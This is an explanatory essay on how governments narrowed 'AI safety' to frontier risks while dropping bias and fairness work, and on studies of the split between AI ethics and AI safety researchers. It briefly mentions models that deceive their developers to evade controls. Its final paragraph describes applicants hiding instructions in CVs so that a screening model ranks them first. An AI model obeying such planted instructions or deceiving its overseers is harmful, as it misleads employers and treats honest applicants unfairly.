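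The evidence is weakest for the claim that these methods find more hazards in frontier AI than the companies' existing workshops do. Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people analyse a real threat using information from the system's developers. They would compare the hazards they find with those the company already knew about, and record the cost. A company could run this pilot in a few months, and would learn more if a separate team analysed the same system with another structured method.

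## What governments count as AI safety

A company that analyses its own system can choose which losses to prioritise. A government can make some of that choice by requiring companies to look for certain harms or by paying officials to look for them. Since 2023, governments have repeatedly changed which harms they include in "AI safety".

### A wide order and a narrower summit

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set eight principles for federal policy. The first required AI to be "safe and secure" and listed dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security. Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy each had a separate principle.

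In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) treats the whole order, from civil rights to biosecurity, as being about safety. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to co-operate on it without agreeing what it means. That fits the politics of the order, but its drafters made sharper distinctions than this suggests. Their definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, included looking for discriminatory outputs. But developers had to report test results to the government only for very large models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could evade human control, so bias in a hiring model did not trigger a report.

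Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they agreed that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy were "critically important", but their agenda for further work covered only frontier AI. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected to this emphasis that week, asking whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes isn't facing an existential threat too.

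Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day, with a remit that was wide on paper. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early tests:

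- abilities that would help criminals or attackers
- effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of control

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Britain removes bias from the remit

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work wouldn't change.

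These statements are hard to reconcile with the founding document. Ten days later, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle said the team had "always focussed on" security, but discrimination had been on the institute's list of early tests fifteen months before. Perhaps the institute had never done much about discrimination. If so, Kyle was right about the staff's daily work, and the change was in what the public could expect of them.

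Kyle narrowed the institute's remit but kept loss of control within it. He told Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. "Security" in the British sense therefore still covers much of what AI safety researchers worry about, but it no longer includes fairness research.

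### The United States removes "safety" and redefines "bias"

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to the outside organisations working with its safety institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. The same day, an executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful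 and ideologically neutral. Federal officials were still supposed to look for bias, but they now used the word to mean political slant rather than unequal treatment of groups, which is what fairness researchers had meant by it.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's new list of tasks included testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies, but nothing about discrimination.

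A year later NIST also took "safety" out of the name of its consortium of about 280 outside organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups, including one with "bias" in its title. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that this group will work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that analysts can use language models for intelligence work. This is unlikely to help people whom models discriminate against, such as women whose CVs are marked down.

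People who follow the institute disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under another name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*).

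MacKenzie has turned out to be mostly right about the testing of frontier models. In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) suggests that the administration became less hands-off because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Carvao's reading is more accurate on accountability to people assessed by AI systems, since no comparable event has revived that work.

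The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, as printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts statutes and documents already issued. After the order, CAISI became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The order does not change any company's duties.

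Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord with the White House the same day. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. These tools are familiar from safety engineering and finance, and a company could use all of them to catch a discriminatory product. Whether any company does will depend on what it asks the auditor to examine.

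### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains parts of all three traditions. Its basic structure is that of product-safety law. Article 3 defines risk as engineers do. Article 9 requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices, and software for uses such as hiring, credit, public benefits and policing.

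The Act applies that method to harms that engineers traditionally left out. Makers must analyse risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and a breach of laws that protect those rights counts as a "serious incident", as a death does. Article 10 requires makers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to correct those biases. As adopted in 2024, the article also let them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they couldn't detect bias any other way. That eases the conflict between privacy and bias checks that arose in the Dutch benefits scandal.

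The part of the EU AI Act closest to AI safety covers general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

| Tradition | Main duties | Articles | When they apply |
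|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Manage foreseeable risks, let people intervene, keep the system accurate and robust | 9, 14, 15 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI fairness research | Check data for bias; some users must assess effects on fundamental rights | 10, 27 | The same dates for Article 10; 2 December 2027 for Article 27 |
| AI safety | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | 51, 55 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

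The dates in the first two rows come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. Without it, the duties for hiring and similar uses would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and companies had to start telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Generators already on the market got extra time to add machine-readable labels. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, had applied since February 2025. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

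As a result, the Act's protections against frontier risks now take effect well before its protections for job applicants, although its text gives the three traditions similar weight. The Commission's main explanation for the delay was that the technical standards companies need for high-risk systems weren't ready.

The rules for frontier models have also become narrower in practice. An official code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with Article 55 and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination. Signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have much more discretion over which of those risks they identify.

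### American state laws on models and on decisions

US states have mostly written separate laws for the two kinds of harm. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill. The Blueprint treated safety as keeping a system's ordinary use within acceptable risk, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025.

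In 2024, Colorado instead passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI, but the law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking legislators to revise it, and after two years of deadlock he signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

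| | California's SB 53 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly large developers of the most powerful models | Developers and users of tools that materially influence important decisions |
| Harm in view | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Refusal or worse terms in work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or government services |
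| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, correct data and offer human review |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $20,000 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws still leave gaps in their coverage of frontier AI. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a similar one would probably be reportable only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls.

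Colorado's replacement AI law is much weaker than the one it repealed. It drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), an organisation must announce that it uses an AI tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person affected can ask for a review by someone trained and able to overrule the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

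Suppose all 10,000 of the retailer's monthly applicants lived in Colorado. The retailer would owe an explanation to the 9,500 or so whom the model kept off the shortlist. These explanations would help the applicants, but none would reveal that equally qualified women reach the shortlist half as often as men, because each covers a single decision. Someone would have to compare the groups to see that, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the retailer must keep records for three years, so the attorney general might discover the gap after someone complains.

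The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply, and for a narrower test of when a tool influences a decision. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both Colorado's law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

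### The International AI Safety Reports

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a regular review of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both sort risks into the same three groups.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Crime using generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
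| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, unequal research capacity between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The 2025 report had a section on bias, which described how models can disadvantage people by race, gender, age or disability, and how attempts to correct this can conflict with accuracy or privacy. The 2026 report has no such section because it covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. That restriction also excluded the environment, privacy and copyright, so fairness wasn't singled out. The narrower scope makes the report easier to keep up to date, but an official who relies on the latest edition will find very little about hiring, although it covers biological weapons at length.

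### Specialisation or abandonment

The best argument for the British change is that only a government can do some of the testing. The institute's founding document noted that tests touching on national security need access to very sensitive knowledge. Outsiders did audit face-analysis software, but they can't check how much a model helps with nerve agents. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also argued that the institute's staff are scientists, who shouldn't be deciding what counts as bias. Robert Linn had made a similar point about definitions of a fair test.

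Scientists can measure a gap in shortlisting rates without deciding how large a gap is tolerable, and they already make that kind of judgement when they call a cyber risk serious. Outsiders usually can't test a model until it is on sale, but an institute that has it before release could run a few thousand CVs through it at little extra cost.

Specialisation protects people only if somebody else does the work that the specialist gives up. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in grants, whereas the taskforce that became the institute started with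 £100 million. Britain hasn't abandoned the subject, because regulators for equality and data protection have larger budgets than the competition and can act against a biased tool. But the money and technical staff went overwhelmingly to the institute.

The case for calling it abandonment is much stronger in the United States. The administration removed fairness from its guidance and told agencies to give low priority to unintentional discrimination, so no federal body took over the fairness work that NIST dropped.

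The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, objects to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argues that frontier models have weaknesses that could endanger national security if the armed forces adopt them. An institute with military partners could find such weaknesses early, but it may find publishing them awkward.

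### Who narrowed the word

Critics of AI safety sometimes hold its advocates responsible for all of this, as part of the distraction argument. The advocates' influence is clearest in the Bletchley agenda's focus on frontier models, the 2026 international report and the state laws on catastrophic risk. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. But those measures increased attention to frontier risks without repealing any protection against bias. California adopted its rules on automated decisions in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53.

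Party politics explains the federal cuts better. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" (quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming the ban might force models to give false answers. The same politics also hurt AI safety advocates, since the administration deleted "safety" along with "fairness" and returned to testing frontier models only when their abilities alarmed it.

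In Colorado, the pressure came mainly from businesses and from a governor who worried about the cost to them. In its letter, the Chamber asks for more time, narrower definitions and an estimate of compliance costs, but doesn't mention extinction or ask the state to concentrate on frontier models. Companies made similar complaints about SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophe.

Britain is the hardest case to assign. Kyle kept the institute's work on loss of control and dropped its work on bias, as some AI safety advocates might have advised. But he did so three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, when Britain had reason to avoid a quarrel with a US administration that regarded work on bias as censorship. The institute has since moved from Kyle's old department, which he had said would look after fairness, to the Cabinet Office, according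 to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*.

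## Why the communities seldom work together

Governments that treat fairness and safety as separate subjects repeat a division that already exists among researchers. Two teams have measured this division by counting who writes papers together and who discusses whose ideas. They found a wide gap, but some of their most striking figures are weaker evidence of it than they seem.

### Who writes with whom

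Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The keywords also determined which side a paper was on. "Reward hacking" counted as safety, for example, and "racial bias" as ethics. Roytburg and Miller called a paper mixed if it matched keywords from both lists, and labelled authors by combining the scores of their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one side.

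Their own table makes this figure harder to interpret. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% had published only on safety and 22% only on ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but that can't be quite what they counted. Someone who has published only on safety can't have written a paper with someone who has published only on ethics, because the joint paper would change at least one of their labels, so a count of only such people would have put every collaboration within one side.

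They also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These figures combine to give exactly 83.1% if every author is placed on one of two sides, so the calculation probably assigned authors who published on both subjects to the side they published on more. If so, the result means that people mostly collaborate with others who lean the same way, although many of them also publish on the other subject. The method produces some of this pattern, because writing a paper together moves both authors' labels toward the same side.

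The 51% is also doubtful, because a paper on explaining credit decisions could match "explainability" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list without drawing on two research traditions. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the labels still depended on the keywords.

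In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also claim that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The nearest figures in their results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and they would probably also connect two groups of authors chosen at random.

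The distances between researchers give clearer evidence of a gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### Who discusses whom

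In the October 2026 version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared the contents of 1,775 ethics papers, from every year of the AIES and FAccT conferences, with those of 1,780 safety papers. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

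One classification lists four ways a paper can treat the other field. In *radical confrontation*, researchers try to discredit it. In *disengagement*, they don't address its arguments. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they set its concerns beside their own without examining how the two interact. In *critical bridging*, they look for shared problems and say openly where they disagree.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two measures. *Engagement* is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and *integration* is how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

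| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Across AI safety and AI ethics, 95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 connected them, and 32 confronted the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were about twice as likely to set the concerns side by side.

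Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the check was no longer independent. Only 100 of the 272 were papers the model had first classed as disengaged, so the check may have missed others that belonged in a different class.

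The term "disengagement" also makes the result sound worse than it is. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as involving a deliberate refusal, but a paper could get the lowest engagement score just by never mentioning the other field. Someone who improves a method for protecting medical records has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Researchers would need the same figure for other neighbouring fields, such as computer security and privacy, to judge whether 95.4% is unusually high.

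The labels for the rarer papers can also be misleading. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" is labelled confrontation, but its argument is serious and well documented, whatever its tone. A paper counts as bridging only if it discusses the other field. A paper that presents one method for solving both a fairness problem and a safety problem, but spends only a sentence on the dispute between the fields, would therefore be labelled coexistence, even though the team behind it may be co-operating better than people who write about co-operation.

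### Where their subjects overlap

Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to document its training data, how it performs on unfamiliar data, how people misuse it and how it should learn human values. About a third of the confrontational papers and a slightly smaller share of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones.

The communities engage with each other much less often on technical work. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Papers that engage with the other field are more likely than disengaged papers to name discrimination as a danger, but less likely to offer a method for reducing it. So researchers who engage with the other field mostly discuss which values AI should serve and who should govern it.

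*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched more widely for safety research and reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled training images. Existential risk came up in the smallest group, alongside systems that modify themselves or tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of older work on making technology safe.

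That conclusion depends on whose work counts as AI safety research. The review searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it includes people who make image classifiers more robust and may never have called themselves AI safety researchers. It excludes LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many self-described AI safety researchers publish. The review is therefore good evidence that research on ordinary failures is abundant, but weaker evidence about what the community founded by Yudkowsky and Bostrom works on.

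### The missing safety engineers

None of these studies measures how either community relates to safety engineering. Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences don't include SAFECOMP, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for AI papers, so an engineer's work on railway signalling would not appear.

This omission makes the division look more like a two-sided dispute than it is. Dobbe, Rismani and Khlaaf have all used engineering methods on questions that matter to both AI communities. A fairness researcher and a safety researcher who have never met may each have written a paper with the same engineer, and a study limited to AI conferences could miss that link.

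The omission may also hide a wider gap, between safety engineering and both AI communities. An article in Public Seminar (2024) traces part of AI ethics to software ethics, which grew out of engineering ethics and dealt mainly with software whose failure could kill. AI safety has borrowed engineering's vocabulary since Yampolskiy's paper of 2011. Yet both AI communities publish mostly at computing conferences that engineers from the aircraft or nuclear industries have little reason to attend. Adding SAFECOMP and *Safety Science* to Roytburg and Miller's network could show whether each community is further from safety engineering than from the other. If so, merging AI ethics and AI safety would still leave out the people with the most experience of preventing accidents.

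### The TESCREAL thesis

The most hostile explanation for the divide is about ideology. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Extropianism* and *cosmism* are forms of transhumanism that look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they came up with the term while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

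As part of their evidence, Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements' descent from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians mailing list, and in the 1990s Bostrom sent it an email with a racist claim about intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, though he expected other developments to make it irrelevant. Gebru and Torres also point out that the same people, organisations and donors appear in several of the movements.

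Critics call this guilt by association. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, guests on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), want a left-wing futurism and have likened the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the term identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, for example, but both expect AI to determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

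The history also can't show that a claim about AI is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were leading eugenicists. Their eugenics is no reason to reject Darlington's definitions of a fair test, which use correlations. Origins matter more in judging a community's values, for instance whose idea of a good future its members have in mind when they talk about humanity's potential.

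Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on history. They say developers should build systems with defined uses because engineers can test those, whereas nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Safety engineers such as Habli make a very similar point about general-purpose models.

The thesis describes the founders of AI safety and some of its main donors much better than its present researchers. *Bridging the Gap* calls it an oversimplification to think that safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism. The evidence for this is indirect. People who expect a catastrophe soon don't need longtermism to want to prevent it, and Brennan notes that most people who worry about AI do expect one soon. Researchers who write papers on noisy data need no view about the far future. A good survey of safety researchers' moral beliefs would be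 better evidence than any of these arguments.

Whether or not the thesis is true, it makes co-operation harder. A fairness researcher who believes it has good reason not to associate herself with AI safety, and a safety researcher accused of carrying on eugenics is unlikely to propose a joint paper. But the acronym is too recent to have caused the separation already present in papers from 2020.

### Disciplines, values and employers

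*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) offers less dramatic explanations, including the communities' different intellectual origins. AI ethics draws on research into algorithmic bias, critical theory and social studies of science. AI safety has roots in control theory and in a close-knit group of people worried about extinction, whose culture Ahmed and colleagues studied. A sociologist who interviews rejected tenants and a mathematician who proves theorems about rational agents would struggle to review each other's papers.

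Their values tend to differ as well. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, since its goal is to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. AI ethics puts more weight on equality and the worst off. Two researchers could agree on all the facts about a housing algorithm and a runaway agent and still disagree about which to work on first. Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape control, because the answer affects how urgent everything else seems.

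Party politics explains less, at least about individuals. Bristow and colleagues found that some people on both the left and the right take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously and some don't. But in the United States, the Trump administration has since rejected much fairness work while returning to tests of frontier models. A safety group that wants the administration's co-operation may now prefer not to associate publicly with fairness researchers.

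Where researchers work probably does a good deal to keep the communities apart. Many safety researchers work for the companies that build frontier models, while Gebru and others left or lost jobs at such companies and now criticise them. A Google employee who wanted to write a paper with Gebru's institute might well need Google's approval. Fairness researchers also resent seeing companies that ignored or punished their warnings spend money on preventing extinction. Bristow and colleagues report that some fairness researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

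Feelings were strong enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, and did not name the people they thanked for commenting on their draft.

Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding, lobbying and other economic pressures may be the main source of confrontation, but a study of published papers can't test that. Someone would have to interview researchers about collaborations they turned down.

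### "Schism" and the two camps

Roytburg and Miller call the division a schism. Emily Bender had objected to that word in a July 2023 essay, arguing that a schism splits a group that was once united, and these two never were. Although organisations worried about extinction helped sponsor the first AIES conference, the groups' histories mostly support her view, since fairness research began with written tests and AI safety with predictions about superhuman machines.

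If the two communities were always separate, anyone who wants them to work together has to show what a particular project would gain from it. People who think a single field split may instead assume that it needs reuniting, and that each side gave up something it used to have. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, a risk-scoring formula and a chatbot may have too little in common for one field to cover both.

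Bristow and colleagues object to the picture of two camps for a different reason. They think it leaves out most of the views people hold, including those of open-source developers, security specialists and people in poorer countries who worry about getting access to the technology at all. People also divide differently on different questions, such as whether AI companies have too much power or whether anyone should publish a powerful model for others to download. For example, someone who fears both extinction and corporate power fits neither camp's stereotype.

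Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotypes could become true. In research on political conflict, *sorting* means that people's opinions increasingly line up with their group, which makes it easier to dismiss outsiders and harder to find anyone both sides trust. Bristow and colleagues don't measure how many people fall outside the camps. The mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data are some evidence that many do, even if the keywords exaggerate their number.

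### Joint work under way

Research on *sociotechnical safety* studies a model together with the people and institutions that use it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what the model can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. For the retailer's screening model, evaluators would check whether it scores women lower, whether recruiters follow its scores, and what happens to women's careers when thousands of employers use similar models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not include this research as a separate category because they found the term's scope unclear, so their count may miss some of the best examples of joint work.

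The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell co-founded, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller published their study in its proceedings in July 2026. They praise the association for bringing the fields together but complain that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks, reviewers from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

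Evaluation looks like the most promising shared problem. About three-quarters of the papers that engage with or integrate the other field's work discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs, and the proportion is almost the same for ethics and safety. Researchers in both fields question whether tests measure what their names suggest. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks are published without a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not".

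Researchers in these fields also need each other where one safeguard can undo another. Filters that reduce toxic language can make a model work less well for marginalised groups, for instance by blocking harmless text that mentions them. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that a model passes only if it resists attempts to make it break its rules and also treats groups fairly. Methods developed in one field can also be useful in another. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions by editing a model's internal representations, using the kind of interpretability methods that AI safety researchers have done much to develop.

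Researchers can campaign together without agreeing on priorities. Bristow and colleagues cite open letters asking for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and for legal protection for outsiders who test companies' models. Auditors need that protection whether they are looking for racial bias or deception.

### Reasons to stay separate

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh favour more joint work on shared problems but don't want the communities to merge. Groups that start from different assumptions may notice different dangers, and a forced compromise could weaken each group. Some of the communities' disagreements are about values, so more evidence won't settle them. Joint work also takes time from specialists who have a clear problem to solve, and it can let a company look responsible just by adding a fairness researcher to a project without changing the project's aims.

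These are good reasons for separate conferences, journals and theories, but they are much weaker when people from both fields are protecting the same product. Suppose some applicants hide instructions in their CVs telling the retailer's model to rank them first. A security team might add a filter that rejects any CV with suspicious wording. If the filter also flags unusual English, it will turn away honest applicants who learned the language as adults. The security team's tests may show only that the attacks have stopped, and a fairness audit of the model's scores won't include people whose CVs never reached the model.
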